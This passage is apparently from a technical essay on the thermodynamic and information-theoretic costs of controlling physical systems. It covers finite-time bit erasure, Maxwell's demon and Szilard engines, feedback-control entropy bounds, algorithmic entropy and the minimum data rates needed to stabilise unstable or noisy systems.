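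ln 2 + Var/(2Dτ) ≤ W/kT ≤ ln 2 + 2Var/(Dτ)

Var is the variance of the bead's initial position, and D = kT/γ is its diffusion coefficient. The Landauer bound remains, and the term added to it is inversely proportional to the duration.

For example, a bead half a micrometer across diffuses in water at about one square micrometer per second. If its wells are one micrometer apart, Var is about 0.25 square micrometers. Erasing the bit in one second then takes between 0.13 and 0.5 kT more work than the Landauer bound. Erasing it in a hundredth of a second takes between 13 and 50 kT more, so nearly all the work is due to the deadline.

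The gap between the two limits comes from how far the bead has to be moved. With plenty of time, a bead that starts on the right has to travel to the middle of the left well. With very little time, it takes less work to push the bead just past the midpoint, block its way back, and let it drift further in afterwards. This halves the distance the bead has to be pushed, which cuts the extra work to a quarter because that work depends on the square of the distance.

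Finding the best route for all possible starting positions at once is an old engineering problem. In 1781 Gaspard Monge asked for the cheapest way to move a pile of sand into a different shape. Here, probability takes the place of sand. The *Wasserstein distance* is the smallest root-mean-square distance that the probability has to move to turn the starting distribution into the final one, and it sets the minimum extra work:

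extra work ≥ γ × (Wasserstein distance)² / τ

Along a line, the best plan keeps the parts of the distribution in order, so the leftmost part at the start is still the leftmost at the end. Each part moves at constant speed.

In *Experimentally achieving minimal dissipation via thermodynamically optimal transport*, Oikawa, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) tested this bound with a half-micrometer silica bead and a laser that could create almost any energy landscape. In one task they moved the bead's distribution by 300 nanometers while halving its width. The optimal plan reached the theoretical minimum within measurement error. A simpler plan, which moved and tightened the trap at a steady rate, took more work. So did a plan that followed the optimal route but changed speed partway, because the fast part added more work than the slow part saved.

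In the experiment, halving the distribution's width raised the free energy by 0.680 ± 0.007 kT, close to the expected kT ln 2. Moving the distribution by 300 nanometers contributed nothing to this increase and added only to the extra work, which disappears as the duration grows.

Oikawa and colleagues then erased a bit with the optimal plan, and the work again matched the finite-time minimum. The bead ended on the correct side 98.4% of the time. Proesmans and colleagues calculated that earlier erasures by the groups of Jun, Gavrilov and Bérut, which used less efficient plans, took about three, four and six times the optimal extra work, respectively.

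These optimal plans require the operator to reshape the landscape freely, including sudden jumps at the start and end, but most devices have only a few controls. *Fast-erasure energy-cost lower bound and its first-order correction under restricted control* (Cai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates the work for an operator who can only tilt the landscape and change the barrier. Those controls act on the whole distribution, including the half that is already on the correct side. For very fast and nearly perfect erasure, the extra work is twice what it would be with full control. That is a small increase for such limited controls, which suggests that the deadline matters much more than how sophisticated the controls are.

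The free-energy bound holds for any technology, but the one-over-duration rule is less general. It depends on γ, and so on the medium, and it assumes that friction stops the bead almost at once when nothing pushes it. The cantilevers of the previous section have much less friction, and they came close to the Landauer bound far faster than the beads did. The extra work needed to meet a deadline therefore depends partly on engineering.

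### Errors

An operator who accepts some failures needs less work. In the companion paper *Optimal finite-time bit erasure under full control* (2020), Proesmans, Ehrich and Bechhoefer give the slow minimum for erasing a random bit with error rate ε:

W = kT [ln 2 + ε ln ε + (1 − ε) ln(1 − ε)]

They also calculate the extra work for very fast erasure. The table gives both. The figures for fast erasure assume two flat wells separated by a thin wall.

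| Error rate | Slow minimum (kT) | Extra work when very fast (kT × Var/Dτ) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.368 | 0.256 |
| 1% | 0.637 | 0.471 |
| 0.1% | 0.685 | 0.497 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |

Accepting a 10% error rate roughly halves both costs. Reducing the error rate below 1% adds little to them, and going from 1% to zero raises the slow minimum by less than 0.06kT. Allowing errors reduces the work because the cases that are hardest to correct can be left alone. In fast erasure, these are the cases in which the bead starts furthest to the right. Oikawa and colleagues measured this trade-off by aiming for final distributions that left part of the probability on the wrong side. The extra work they measured, multiplied by the duration, fell on a single curve that rose with accuracy, as the theory predicted.

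### Why certainty is out of reach

Perfect erasure would take 0.693kT on average, as the last row of the table shows, but no finite process erases perfectly. Raising the right well by 14kT reduces the chance that the bead is still there to just below one in a million, but no finite height reduces it to zero. In the rare run when the bead stays there, the operator has to lift it the whole way.

*A general derivation and quantification of the third law of thermodynamics* (Masanes and Oppenheim, 2017) focuses on this worst case. The third law says that no process can cool a system to absolute zero in a finite time and a finite number of steps. A system at absolute zero is in its lowest-energy state, but Masanes and Oppenheim note that the difficulty comes from the target's low entropy, so the same limit applies to erasing a bit whose states all have the same energy. They prove that perfect preparation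 needs either an infinitely large heat bath or unlimited work in the worst case. In a finite time, a machine can interact with only a finite part of the bath and put only a finite amount of work into it, so it cannot prepare the target perfectly.

For a bath of thermal radiation, *A derivation (and quantification) of the third law of thermodynamics* (2014), an earlier version of the work, gives the lowest reachable temperature after time t as a constant divided by t⁷. The exponent is seven because the volume of bath within reach grows as t³ and the worst-case work, which enters the bound to the fourth power, grows as t. Doubling the time lowers the limit by a factor of at most 128. The proof assumes that the bath's heat capacity is positive. A bath with negative heat capacity would in principle allow perfect cooling in finite time, but Masanes and Oppenheim regard such a bath as unphysical.

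That limit allows the operator complete control over every particle in the bath. Van Vu and Saito (2024), in *Time-Cost-Error Trade-Off Relation in Thermodynamics*, derive a stricter one for systems that jump at random between separate states:

final error ≥ initial error × e^(−Cτ)

The quantity C is the fastest rate at which the system can jump from any wrong state to the target, multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1 that rises with the entropy produced per jump. If a random bit can leave the wrong state at a rate of at most 1,000 per second, reducing its error to one in a million takes at least 13 milliseconds, and reducing it to one in a trillion takes at least 27. If each jump produces only 0.02k of entropy, reaching one in a million takes over 70 milliseconds. For systems with two energy levels, *Optimal Finite-Time Thermodynamics of Effective Two-Level Systems* (2025) also finds a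 minimum duration for each error rate, which depends on how many states share each level.

Van Vu and Saito point out an exception to their bound. Sliding a partition from the right end of a box to the middle guarantees that a particle inside ends up on the left. The bound doesn't apply because the partition removes states from the system instead of making them unlikely. But the partition has to be completely impenetrable, and a real one made of atoms presents only a finite energy barrier. Keeping the particle on the left is also a separate problem from moving it there.

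The formula for finite-time erasure raises a similar puzzle, since it gives a finite amount of work for zero error in a finite time. It does so because it assumes unlimited control, including an infinitely thin barrier that never leaks. *Landauer vs. Nernst* (Taranto, Bakhshinezhad and colleagues, 2021) treats control as a resource alongside energy and time, and shows that a quantum system can be prepared perfectly if any one of the three is unlimited. Its measure of *control complexity* is, roughly, how many different energy levels of the surrounding machinery a single operation has to act on.

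A simple calculation shows how the three resources can be traded for one another. Suppose an operator resets a random bit by swapping its contents with those of a bit in a machine. The machine's bit has an energy gap between 0 and 1 and is at thermal equilibrium, so it is nearly always 0 if the gap is large. One swap with a gap of 14kT reduces the error to just under one in a million, but takes 7kT of work, ten times the Landauer bound. The swap leaves the machine's bit far from equilibrium, and most of the work becomes heat when that bit returns to equilibrium.

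The operator can reach the same error with fourteen swaps, using machine bits with gaps of kT, 2kT and so on up to 14kT. Each swap then disturbs the machine only slightly, and the total work falls to 0.96kT. With 140 swaps in steps of 0.1kT, the work is 0.72kT. More swaps take more time. The operator could save that time by combining the swaps into one operation, but it would have to act on 140 different gaps at once. Reaching zero error at exactly the Landauer bound would require infinitely many gaps.

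The operator in this example has a source of work and can carry out any operation precisely. Taranto and colleagues also consider a process driven only by a heat engine, in which the operator only switches interactions on and off. Perfect preparation then requires unlimited time or unlimited control complexity, because unlimited energy is no longer enough. Even with unlimited time or complexity, it takes more energy than the Landauer bound.

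Getting very close to certainty is much easier than reaching it. Reducing the error from one in a million to one in a trillion takes fourteen more swaps, with energy gaps from 15kT to 28kT, and adds about 0.00001kT to the average work.

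## Can information take the place of energy?

In the earlier sections, the operator reset the bead without looking at it. An operator who looks first can reset it without doing any work. If the bead is in the left well, the operator does nothing. If it is in the right well, the operator slowly rotates the whole double well by half a turn, which carries the bead to the left without changing its energy. Neither case releases the kT ln 2 of heat that a blind reset must release.

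James Clerk Maxwell raised this puzzle in 1871. He imagined a vessel of air divided in two, and a being that watches the molecules and opens a small hole only for fast ones going one way and slow ones going the other. One side heats up and the other cools without the being doing any work, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. An engine could then run on the temperature difference. The being soon became known as Maxwell's demon.

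A purely mechanical demon doesn't work, as Bennett explains in *Demons, Engines and the Second Law* (1987). A spring-loaded trapdoor that covers the hole and opens in only one direction would need a spring weak enough for a single molecule to push the door open. Marian Smoluchowski pointed out in 1912 that collisions would soon make such a door jiggle as randomly as the molecules do. It would then let as many molecules back as it let through, so a working demon has to find out where the molecules are.

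### Szilard's engine

In 1929 the physicist Leo Szilard reduced Maxwell's demon to a machine with a single molecule moving in a cylinder at temperature T, with a piston at each end. The table gives the minimum work the operator must do at each step of Bennett's version of the cycle. Negative figures are work the operator gains.

| Step | Work |
|---|---|
| Insert a wall in the middle of the cylinder | 0 |
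| Record in a blank memory which half the molecule is in | 0 |
| Push in the piston on the empty side until it touches the wall | 0 |
| Remove the wall | 0 |
| Let the molecule push the piston back out | −kT ln 2 |
| Reset the memory to blank | kT ln 2 |

Pushing in the piston takes no work because nothing is in its way. When the molecule later pushes it back, the one-molecule gas expands to its full volume and does kT ln 2 of work, as much as compressing it slowly would take. The cylinder walls replace the energy the molecule loses with heat from outside, so it doesn't slow down. After five steps the engine has turned heat into work, and the only other change is that the memory now holds a random bit. Resetting that bit uses up all the work the operator has gained.

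The record matters only when choosing the piston. *A Demon that remembers* (2026) notes that wrong information is worse than none, since the engine then absorbs work instead of delivering it. In Bennett's version, an operator who chose the wrong piston would be trying to compress the molecule into zero volume.

An operator with an imperfect record can hedge. Suppose the record is right 90% of the time and indicates that the molecule is in the left half. The operator lets the left side expand to 90% of the cylinder's volume instead of all of it. If the record was right, the molecule does 0.59kT of work. If it was wrong, the operator does 1.61kT of work compressing the right side. The average gain is 0.37kT, a little over half of what a perfect record would yield.

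### What a bit of information is worth

The quantity that sets this gain is the *mutual information* between the system and the memory, which is how much knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other. If x is the state of the system and y the state of the memory, then in nats

I = Σ p(x, y) ln [ p(x, y) / p(x)p(y) ].

The mutual information between x and the record is zero when the two are unrelated, and it equals the entropy of x when the record determines x. For the record that is right 90% of the time, it is 0.37 nats, which matches the gain of 0.37kT.

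Sagawa and Ueda prove that no procedure can do better. For a system that starts at thermal equilibrium, the work W needed to raise its free energy by ΔF, when the operator's actions depend on what the memory holds, is on average

W ≥ ΔF − kT I.

The proof uses the fact that the joint entropy of the system and the memory equals the sum of their separate entropies minus their mutual information, I. The memory does not change while the operator uses the record. If the correlation disappears, that alone raises the joint entropy by I. The second law requires only that the total entropy of the system, memory and heat bath does not fall, so the system and the bath together may lose up to I of entropy. If some correlation remains at the end, the operator has used only the difference between the initial and final mutual information.

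The memory has its own costs. Let H be the entropy of the recorded results and ΔF_mem the rise in the memory's free energy when it goes from blank to written. Sagawa and Ueda's bounds are then

measuring: W ≥ ΔF_mem − kT H + kT I

resetting: W ≥ −ΔF_mem + kT H

and the two together take at least kT I. This cancels the most that the operator could have saved by using the record.

The design of the memory determines whether the operator does work when measuring or when resetting. If the memory is a bead in a double well and "blank" means the left well, measuring can be done without work and the reset takes kT ln 2. Sagawa and Ueda describe a memory that requires the work during measurement instead. It is a molecule in a box, and it is blank when the molecule can move through the whole box. To record a result, the operator compresses the molecule into the left or right half, which takes kT ln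 2. The reset then takes no work, because the operator lets the molecule expand.

Ji, Gour and Wilde (2026), in *Fundamental Limits for Thermodynamic Control with Quantum Feedback*, extend the bound to memories that are in a joint quantum state with the system. The inequality is the same except that quantum mutual information replaces classical mutual information, but the reduction in required work can be larger. Complete classical knowledge of a random bit reduces the minimum work needed to erase it to zero. If the bit is entangled with the memory, the minimum can fall below zero, so that erasure cools the surroundings instead of heating them. Ji and colleagues also show that the traditional second law still holds once one counts the acquisition, processing and reset of the quantum information.

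### Demons in the laboratory

Toyabe, Sagawa and colleagues (2010), in *Information heat engine*, report the first experiment to turn information into free energy in the way Szilard proposed. They pinned a pair of joined plastic beads, each 287 nanometers across, to a glass surface so that the pair could only rotate. Electric fields gave the pair an energy landscape like a spiral staircase, with steps low enough for thermal motion to carry it from one to the next. Left alone, the pair mostly moved down the staircase.

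A camera recorded the angle at the start of each 44-millisecond cycle. In about 6% of cycles, the pair had wandered into a particular region partway up a step, and a computer then shifted the staircase so that the next drop led up the staircase. The shift removed energy from the pair. With a delay of 1.1 milliseconds between observation and response, the pair climbed, and its free energy rose by 0.062kT per cycle more than the work done on it. Each observation supplied 0.22 nats, so the experiment converted 28% of the information into free energy. With longer delays, the beads had already left the region when the staircase shifted, and they moved down.

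Koski, Maisi and colleagues (2014) came much closer to the ideal cycle in *Experimental realization of a Szilard engine with a single electron*. Their "cylinder" was a pair of tiny metal islands at a tenth of a degree above absolute zero, with one extra electron that could be on either. A detector found which island held the electron, a quick change of voltage trapped it there, and a slow return to the starting voltage drew heat from the islands. Over 2,944 cycles, the engine delivered an average of 0.75 kT ln 2 of work per cycle, and 0.9 kT ln 2 in the cycles where the response matched the electron's position. Without the detector, half the responses would have been wrong, and the engine would have consumed 1.55 kT ln 2 per cycle.

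These averages imply that about 3% of the responses were wrong and that a wrong response lost about 4 kT ln 2 of work. A record with that error rate carries about 0.8 bits, so the engine delivered most of the work that its information allowed.

More recent engines handle larger systems. *Piston-Like Information Engine I* (2025) describes a microscopic piston that holds a suspension of many small particles. Measurement and feedback compress the suspension, raising its osmotic pressure, and the experimenters then extract mechanical work as it expands. *A neural-network Maxwell's demon learns cold damping for work extraction* (2026) simulated a jiggling oscillator and used a neural network to choose how to move a trap in response to measurements. When the network received the oscillator's velocity, it almost reached the theoretical limit on extracted power by rediscovering cold damping, a technique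 physicists already use to cool small mechanical devices.

None of these machines saves energy overall. Toyabe and colleagues point out that their demon consisted of ordinary computers, which used more energy than the beads gained. They see the effect as a way to supply energy to very small machines that nobody can drive directly. As *Information Thermodynamics* (2011) stresses, the work done on the demon never has to reach the engine. The engine needs only the information from the demon and takes its energy from the surrounding heat.

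### How far can observation narrow a system?

The Sagawa–Ueda bounds concern work. Steering also raises a more direct question, which is how much an observation can reduce the number of states a system might be in. Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd answered it by comparing two kinds of control. In *open-loop control* the controller acts without observing the system's current state. In *feedback control* it measures the state and chooses its action accordingly. Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000) proves that

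ΔH_feedback ≤ ΔH_open + I

where ΔH_feedback is the fall in the system's entropy under feedback, ΔH_open is the largest fall that open-loop control can achieve, and I is the mutual information between the system and the controller, all in bits. Each bit observed therefore removes at most one additional bit of entropy.

Touchette and Lloyd's later *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* gives a short proof. Once the controller has observed the system and chosen an action, it is equivalent to an open-loop controller that starts from a smaller range of possible states. The observation has reduced the average uncertainty from H to H − I. The action can remove at most ΔH_open more, so at least H − I − ΔH_open remains for someone who knows which action the controller took. The uncertainty can't be smaller for someone who doesn't know.

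In the theorem, ΔH_open must be the best result from any starting distribution, not just the actual one. Suppose an object is equally likely to be in any of four positions, and the controller may press one of two buttons once. Button A moves the object to position 1 if it is in 1 or 2, and otherwise leaves it alone. Button B moves it to position 1 if it is in 3 or 4, but moves it from 1 to 3 and from 2 to 4. Pressing either button without observing the object lowers the entropy from 2 bits to 1.5. A controller that first observes which pair of positions the object is in (1 and 2, or 3 and 4) can always bring it to position 1. This removes all 2 bits, so one observed bit improves the result by 1.5 bits.

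This is consistent with the theorem, because button A removes a full bit when the object is certain to be in position 1 or 2, so ΔH_open is 1. But the observation here also made a powerful action usable, so "one bit for one bit" is not a reliable guide to what an observation is worth in a particular situation.

Touchette and Lloyd give a simpler example, in which the system is a single bit and the controller can either leave it alone or flip it, as a NOT gate does. Neither action can lower the entropy by itself, since each sends the two states to two different states. Choosing between the actions at random raises the entropy, unless the bit is already completely random. But a controller that sees the bit can flip it when it is 1 and leave it when it is 0, so it always ends as 0. If the bit was completely random, the controller has gained one bit of information and removed one bit of entropy,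 as did the operator who turned the double well at the start of this section.

If a sensor is wrong 10% of the time, it supplies 0.53 bits of information about a random bit, and the controller removes the same amount of entropy. But the same sensor is useless for a bit that already has a 90% chance of being 0. It still supplies 0.21 bits of information, but when it reads 1, the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so flipping it achieves nothing.

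The amount of entropy a controller removes also depends on how it responds to a noisy reading. Suppose an object's position and the sensor's error both follow bell curves with the same spread. If the controller moves the object back by the full reading, it replaces the original uncertainty with the sensor's error, so the entropy doesn't change. If it moves the object back by half the reading, it removes half a bit of entropy, which equals all the information the reading provided.

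Cao and Feito (2008) show in *Thermodynamics of feedback controlled systems* that when a controller observes a system repeatedly, each further observation lowers the entropy only by the information it adds to what the earlier control actions already imply. They measure information by the controller's actions rather than by its readings, so two readings that lead to the same action count as one. A more detailed measurement therefore gives no further benefit unless the detail changes what the controller does.

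### Why some actions need no observation

The ball in the valley reaches the bottom without being observed, and a blind reset brings the bead to the left from either side. Touchette and Lloyd call such actions *dissipative*, meaning that the action itself takes several of the system's states to fewer. In this sense even an infinitely slow erasure is dissipative, although it wastes no free energy. For a reset of one random bit, ΔH_open is already 1, the bit's full entropy, so observing the bit first cannot reduce its entropy further.

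The underlying laws never turn two different states into the same one, so information about the ball's starting position ends up in the motion of molecules in the ground and the air, where nobody can read it. Flipping a bit moves no entropy into the surroundings, so a controller that relies on flipping must know the bit's state first. The operator can therefore either measure the state first or let the environment absorb the entropy.

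This helps explain why so much everyday steering works without sensors. Walls, funnels, grooves and friction all take systems from many possible starting states to a few final ones by releasing heat.

### Does gaining knowledge take work?

In *The Second Law of Thermodynamics, and Engines of Cognition*, Yudkowsky claims that one system can't gain mutual information about another without interacting with it and doing thermodynamic work. Otherwise, he argues, one could build a Maxwell's demon and break the second law. If he is right, forming accurate beliefs always requires thermodynamic work.

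Bennett's article describes an apparent counterexample, a device that makes the measurement in Szilard's engine with practically no work. A frame with a piston above each half of the cylinder comes down slowly. The piston over the empty half sinks all the way, but the molecule's pressure holds up the other one, so the frame tilts. The tilt pushes a small key to one side, and a pin then locks the key in place. When the frame rises again, the molecule returns the work done to compress it. The key's position now records which half the molecule is in, and every step was reversible.

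But the key had to start in a known neutral position, just as the atom that took up the switch's entropy had to start in a low-entropy state. If the key had started in a random position, the device would have needed to reset it first, so even a measurement that requires no energy uses up blank memory.

A blank bit is equivalent to kT ln 2 of work, which can be extracted by running slow erasure backwards. Yudkowsky seems to have this equivalence in mind, because he adds that the distinction between spending work on measurement and spending it on erasure is only a matter of words. The Sagawa–Ueda bounds largely support him for a complete cycle, since the total work is the same whichever step it is spent on.

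The claim is too strong, though, if it refers to the moment of learning. A controller with a trillion blank bits can record a trillion bits of observations before it has to do any work. For some of those bits, it may never have to do any. If it hasn't yet used a record and the system hasn't changed, it can run the measurement backwards and recover the blank memory without doing work. Sagawa and Ueda's total applies to a memory that has lost contact with the system before the reset.

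Once the controller runs out of blank memory, it can continue only by erasing old records. Bennett compares these records to yesterday's newspaper, which was useful when it was fresh but now takes up space. A demon with a very large memory could put off erasing, but its engine would not run in a true cycle, because the memory would become more random each time round.

The amounts of energy are tiny. A blank terabyte memory, used as fuel at room temperature, would yield at most 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ joules, enough to lift a milligram by about two millimeters.

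### Three ways to narrow a system

Daniel C describes three ways for an agent to narrow the possible states of one part of the world, given that total entropy can't fall. The agent can release waste heat into the environment, as in a blind reset. It can measure the system and let its own memory fill up, as Maxwell's demon does. Or it can use mutual information it already has.

Using existing information doesn't require entropy to increase anywhere. Suppose a driver has a list of where each of the ten pallets on a building site stands. At first, an outsider doesn't know what is on the list or where the pallets are, but the two agree, so their joint entropy is no greater than that of the list alone. Once the driver has moved the pallets to where they should be, the outsider knows where they are but still doesn't know what is on the list. The pallets have lost their entropy, and the joint entropy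 hasn't changed. Similarly, Yudkowsky points out that someone who knew the position and velocity of every molecule in a glass of warm water could in principle extract electricity from it and leave ice behind.

However, if the driver wrote the list while walking round the site, writing it used up blank paper, and the whole operation is the demon's method in two steps. Daniel C describes the demon this way too. An agent has therefore usually produced heat or used up blank memory to get the information it already has, but that information still makes a real difference to what the next task requires.

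Daniel C also objects to the way physicists usually define entropy. If entropy depends on somebody's probabilities, then the free space in a demon's memory seems to depend on what an outside observer believes about it. But a change in the observer's beliefs shouldn't affect the demon's ability to sort molecules.

Ebtekar and Hutter (2023), in *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics*, use a definition by the computer scientist Péter Gács that needs no probabilities. The *algorithmic entropy* of a single state x is

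S(x) = K(x) + log₂ π(x)

where K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints a description of the state, and π(x) is the volume of phase space that the description covers. A memory full of zeros has low algorithmic entropy, and so does one that holds the first million binary digits of π, because a short program can print either. A million recorded coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than a million bits.

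This changes how much heat must be released to clear a memory. A million binary digits of π look random to someone who doesn't recognize them, and erasing them blindly releases a million times kT ln 2. But a machine could compute the digits reversibly, by Bennett's method, and subtract them from the memory with arbitrarily little dissipation. Ebtekar and Hutter prove a version of Landauer's principle for such cases. Up to a small constant, the heat released is at least kT ln 2 for each bit by which K falls, unless a random fluctuation reduces it. The chance that a fluctuation saves more than 20 bits' worth of heat is about one in a million.

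Daniel C applies this to all three methods. An agent can compress the entropy it is about to release, if it does so before the heat mixes with the surroundings. It can also compress its records to fit more observations in the same memory. A short program that predicts the system's state counts as existing information about it, even if the agent never measured anything. For states drawn from a known distribution, the average algorithmic entropy equals the ordinary entropy up to a constant, so the earlier bounds on average costs still hold.

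The definition depends on which computer runs the programs. Ebtekar and Hutter calculate that even if translating between two computers took a 12-gigabyte program, far larger than any practical translator they know of, the entropies defined by the two computers would differ by at most 10⁻¹² joules per kelvin. That difference is negligible for a glass of water but would exceed the entire entropy of a memory of a few gigabytes, so for such a memory the result relies on real translators being much shorter.

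A more serious limitation for an agent is that no general procedure can find the shortest program for an arbitrary state. A machine can erase the digits of π with little energy only if it has recognized them. Algorithmic entropy sets the minimum energy for erasure under the best possible compression, but an agent that hasn't found the pattern must use as much energy to erase its memory as if the contents were random.

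## What does it cost to keep a system at its target?

Some systems stay at their target without further work once an operator has brought them there. Others drift away as soon as the operator stops correcting them, and the minimum work needed to hold them at the target depends on how fast they drift.

### Targets that need no upkeep

Once a steel frame is bolted together, it stays up without a continuing supply of energy. The beams would have less free energy lying on the ground, but they would have to cross an energy barrier to get there. For example, a two-kilogram brick behind a lip one centimeter high has to gain 0.2 joules, or about 5 × 10¹⁹ kT, to get over it. The chance that thermal motion supplies an energy E falls roughly as e^(−E/kT), so the brick stays where it is.

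In small systems the height of the barrier matters much more. *Towards Gigayear Storage Using a Silicon-Nitride/Tungsten Based Medium* (2013) calculates how high it must be to preserve data for a million years. If thermal motion makes a billion attempts per second to flip each bit, and the designers accept losing one bit in 100,000, a barrier of 63kT is enough, and 70kT is enough for a billion years. The barrier can be this low because each extra 2.3kT multiplies the lifetime by ten. At 21kT, the same bit would flip about once a second.

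A crystal below its melting point stays intact for a different reason. It is at thermal equilibrium, where free energy is lowest, so when thermal motion shakes a molecule loose from ice at −10 °C, that molecule or another one tends to settle back into the lattice. Ice also grows back after a larger disturbance, such as being chipped, if there is water around it. A frame that a crane has knocked over stays on the ground, because a barrier protects a target only from disturbances too weak to cross it.

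Raising a barrier takes almost no work if the system is rarely on top of it, so durability need not require energy. The limits that Proesmans and colleagues derived for erasing a bit with full control don't depend on the barrier's height, because an operator with full control can lower the barrier first. *Shortcuts to Thermodynamic Computing* (2018) finds that the work needed to erase a bit in a given time grows nearly in proportion to how long the bit would otherwise last, but this result is for one particular way of designing the erasure.

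### Instability and the data-rate theorem

*Theory and implementation of event-triggered stabilization over digital channels* (Khojasteh, Hedayatpour and Franceschetti, 2019) describes a system that does need active control to stay at its target. Two small propellers push an 18-centimeter plywood sheet left or right to keep it balanced on its end. When the sheet leans, gravity makes it lean further. Near the vertical, a small deviation grows as e^(7.32t), with t in seconds, so it doubles every 95 milliseconds, or 10.56 times a second.

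Suppose the controller knows the sheet's angle only to within a certain range. The range doubles every 95 milliseconds, and halving it takes one bit of new information. The controller therefore needs at least 10.56 bits per second, however wide the range was initially.

This is a simple case of the *data-rate theorem*, which gives the lowest information rate that can keep an unstable system's deviation from growing without limit. For a linear system,

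information rate > Σ λᵢ nats per second

where λᵢ are the growth rates of the deviations that grow. Deviations that shrink by themselves add nothing. If the system instead moves in steps, and each step multiplies a deviation by a, the threshold is log₂ a bits per step. Kostina and Hassibi (2016), in *Rate-cost tradeoffs in control*, trace the theorem to work on systems with a single unstable variable, which Tatikonda and Mitter extended to any number of variables.

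The threshold doesn't depend on the width of the target. If nothing else disturbs the sheet, keeping it within a tenth of a degree of vertical takes the same minimum rate as keeping it within a whole degree.

In the experiment, the sensor's messages to the controller contained only 8.66 bits per second when the delay was at most 6 milliseconds. This rate is below the threshold but doesn't violate the theorem, because a message's arrival time also gave the controller information. The sensor sent a message only when the controller's estimate had become too inaccurate. When delays of up to 15 milliseconds made the timing less informative, each message had to contain 7 bits instead of 1.

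The exact minimum is slightly higher when the controller receives one message per step, because the number of different possible messages must be a whole number. *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) proves that the smallest number that works is the next whole number above a. One yes-or-no message per step is enough for any system whose deviations less than double at each step. Most of the time, the message indicates which side of the target the system is on, and the controller pushes the other way. Occasionally, it indicates whether the system is still within the expected range. If an unusually large disturbance has pushed the system out of that range, the controller widens the range until it finds the system again.

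Touchette and Lloyd apply the same reasoning to a chaotic system, the logistic map:

xₙ₊₁ = r xₙ (1 − xₙ)

At r = 3.7825, x jumps irregularly between 0 and 1. It would stay at 0.7355 if it landed there exactly, but each step multiplies a small deviation by about 1.78. In Touchette and Lloyd's simulation, the controller slightly adjusted r whenever x fell between 0.725 and 0.745, to send the next value closer to 0.7355. They switched the control on at step 50 and off at step 150. While it was on, x settled close to 0.7355, and the irregular jumps returned as soon as it stopped.

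Every allowed value of r stretches small intervals, so adjusting r without measuring x can't narrow the range of x. To keep x within an interval of width ε, the controller has to measure it to within about ε/1.78 before each step. This takes at least log₂ 1.78 = 0.83 bits per step, whether ε is 0.02 or 0.0002. A narrower interval needs a finer instrument but not more bits per step, because the previous step has already left x within a narrower range.

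When noise disturbs a system, keeping it within a narrower target takes more information per step. Suppose each step multiplies deviations by 1.5 and then adds a random disturbance of up to B in either direction. Kostina and colleagues show that a controller with one bit per step can at best keep the deviation below B/(1 − 1.5/2), or 4B. By the same reasoning, four bits per step lower this limit to 1.1B. No information rate can lower it below B, because the latest disturbance always comes after the latest correction.

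For noise that follows a bell curve with variance s, Kostina and Hassibi give the minimum rate that holds the mean-square deviation at b:

information rate ≥ log₂ a + ½ log₂ [b/(b − s)] bits per step

With a = 1.5, a very loose target takes 0.6 bits per step, the threshold of the data-rate theorem. Holding b at twice the noise variance takes 1.1 bits per step, and holding it at 1.01 times the variance takes 3.9. Noise affects the rate needed for a given precision but not the rate needed for stability (*LQG Control with Minimum Directed Information*, 2015).

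These results are for linear systems. In nonlinear systems, holding the system at a point is a fundamentally different problem from holding it within a set, according to *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019).

### How fast does entropy grow without control?

A bead in still water has no instability, so the data-rate theorem gives it a threshold of zero, but noise still makes it drift from where the operator put it. *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* (Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound that covers both noise and instability. The *passive entropy rate* is how fast the system's entropy would grow at the moment someone switched the control off. While the control is on, information about the system has to reach the control actions at least that fast.

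The proof resembles Touchette and Lloyd's theorem on feedback. In a steady state, the control must remove entropy as fast as the uncontrolled motion adds it. Leighton and colleagues consider actions that shift the system, such as nudging a bead or flipping a bit. Shifting all possible states by the same amount leaves the entropy unchanged, so the control can lower it only if the shift depends on the state. The entropy it removes is then at most the information its actions contain about the system's state.

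They begin with a bit that flips at random, at an average rate γ in either direction, while a controller tries to keep it at 0. Let p be the chance that it is 0. When the control stops, p falls at a rate of γ(2p − 1), and the entropy rises by ln[p/(1 − p)] per unit of that fall. Multiplying the two gives

information rate ≥ γ(2p − 1) ln[p/(1 − p)] nats per second.

The table converts this to bits and measures time in units of 1/γ, the average time between uncontrolled flips.

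| Chance that the bit is right | Minimum information per mean flip time (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 2.5 |
| 0.99 | 6.5 |
| 0.999 | 9.9 |
| 0.999999 | 19.9 |

Correcting one flip can take more than one bit because the controller also has to determine when the flip happened. To keep the bit right 99% of the time, it has to correct each flip within about a hundredth of the mean time between flips, and identifying one interval out of a hundred takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits. Making errors ten times rarer therefore adds about 3.3 bits.

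The controller that needs the least information sometimes flips a bit that was already right. To hold p at 0.7, it flips wrong bits at a rate of 2.33γ and right ones at 0.43γ. A controller that never flipped a right bit could hold the same p by flipping wrong ones at only 1.33γ, but each flip would show for certain that the bit had been wrong, which is more information than the task requires. The best strategy amounts to running the random flips backwards in time. Leighton and colleagues prove that this kind of strategy reaches their bound exactly when the uncontrolled motion is the same in every state. They conjecture that it comes close for other systems, and it does in their examples.

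The bound for a particle diffusing freely along a line is easy to derive. Let the control keep its position in a bell curve with standard deviation σ, whose entropy is ½ ln(2πeσ²) nats. When the control stops, σ² grows at a rate of 2D, where D is the diffusion constant. The entropy therefore grows at ½ × 2D/σ², which gives

information rate ≥ D/σ² nats per second.

The particle takes a time of about σ²/D to diffuse across the target, and the controller needs roughly one new nat of information in that time, so halving the target's width quadruples the information rate. For a given standard deviation, a bell-curve target takes less information than any other shape.

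The half-micrometer bead from the section on deadlines has a diffusion coefficient D of about one square micrometer per second. Holding it to within a micrometer of its target takes at least 1.4 bits per second, and holding it to within a nanometer takes at least 1.4 million.

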